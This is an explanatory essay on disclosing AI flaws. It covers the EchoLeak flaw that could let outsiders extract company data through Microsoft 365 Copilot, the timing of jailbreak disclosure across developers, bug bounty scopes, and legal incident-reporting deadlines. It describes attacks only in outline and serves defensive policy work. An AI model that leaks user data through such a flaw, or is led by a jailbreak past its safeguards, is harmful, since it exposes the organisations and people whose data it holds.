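In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The flaw, called EchoLeak, could let an outsider obtain that data without any employee clicking on a link. The researchers reported it to Microsoft, which, according to Fortune, tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and then completed the repair. Aim published its account on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

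Under a strict 90-day deadline, Aim would have published by about the start of May, possibly before the repair was complete. Only Microsoft could fix Copilot, so publishing would have helped attackers immediately, but it would also have let customers decide whether to switch the assistant off. Aim chose to wait, which left customers without that option for months. As a compromise, Microsoft could have restricted Copilot's access to outside emails until the repair worked, which would have reduced the danger without revealing the flaw.

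Jailbreaks are harder to handle because the same one may work on models from several companies. If a researcher tells only one developer, that developer's announcement of a fix can alert attackers to the same weakness in other companies' models. If the researcher tells ten developers and each has a 3% chance of leaking the information, there is a 26% chance of at least one leak. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, partly because of leaks and partly because it has found that wider sharing can slow down patches.

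*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, March 2025) proposes a system for such cases. Researchers would describe AI flaws in a standard report, covering what the flaw does, how to reproduce it and which systems it may affect. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of harms, not just conventional security flaws, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to the developers, deployers and other organisations that might need to act.

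A central body would spare researchers from finding the right contact at every company, and developers could agree on a publication date. Its records of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, so it would have to limit access and tell each company only about flaws that probably affect it. The proposal would help developers discover sooner that they need to fix a flaw, though it wouldn't make the fix any easier.

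Developers often handle reports of security flaws separately from reports of bad model behaviour. A version of Anthropic's rules on the reporting site HackerOne excludes adversarial testing of its models and gives a different address for jailbreak reports. Google's bug bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks, which Google asks people to report within the product. This separation makes sense internally because different teams handle the reports, but a researcher whose finding involves both a jailbreak and leaked data may not know which rules apply.

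Some programmes also prevent researchers from publishing what they find. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that could defeat all the tested biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Confidentiality is reasonable when a jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But a researcher bound by it can't set a deadline for publication, so the developer needs some other source of pressure, such as an independent body that sees the report and checks progress on a fix.

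A deadline also works differently when no complete repair is possible. A researcher and a developer could instead agree on a measurable target for an updated filter and a date for publishing the result. They could describe the harm and the success rate while leaving out the wording of the attack, though Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that even this could help an attacker. Old copies of downloadable models stay vulnerable indefinitely, and publishing a working jailbreak helps people misuse any copies they have kept. Responsible operators of those copies still need a warning so that they can add their own filters. Secrecy is therefore useful only while the developer is preparing protection, and warning those operators early may be better than waiting a long time for a perfect fix.

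### Legal deadlines for telling the authorities

Several new laws require companies to report flaws or incidents quickly. The time limits below are for telling the authorities, not for finishing a repair.

| Law | What the company must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw in its product that attackers are using | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation |
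| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are using it. A separate part, which applies from December 2027, requires manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay" but sets no deadline in days.

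The AI Act's time limits in the table apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests time limits for the first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

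California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Both concern severe dangers from frontier models, so developers don't have to report an ordinary jailbreak that produces offensive text. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

A company could meet all these limits and still leave the flaw open for months. Even if the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty had covered Copilot in early 2025, EchoLeak would not have triggered it, because Microsoft knew of no attacks. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 sets repair deadlines for the federal agencies that run the software, but it doesn't bind the vendors that write the patches.

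Early reports can help authorities warn other potential victims, but they also let more people know about an unfixed flaw. While the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act in 2023, dozens of security experts objected that governments would hold a list of exploited, unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or governments could misuse. In exceptional cases, the final law lets authorities delay passing a report to other countries. A company can reduce the risk further by sending only what the early warning requires and leaving the technical details for later reports, when more of its users may be protected.
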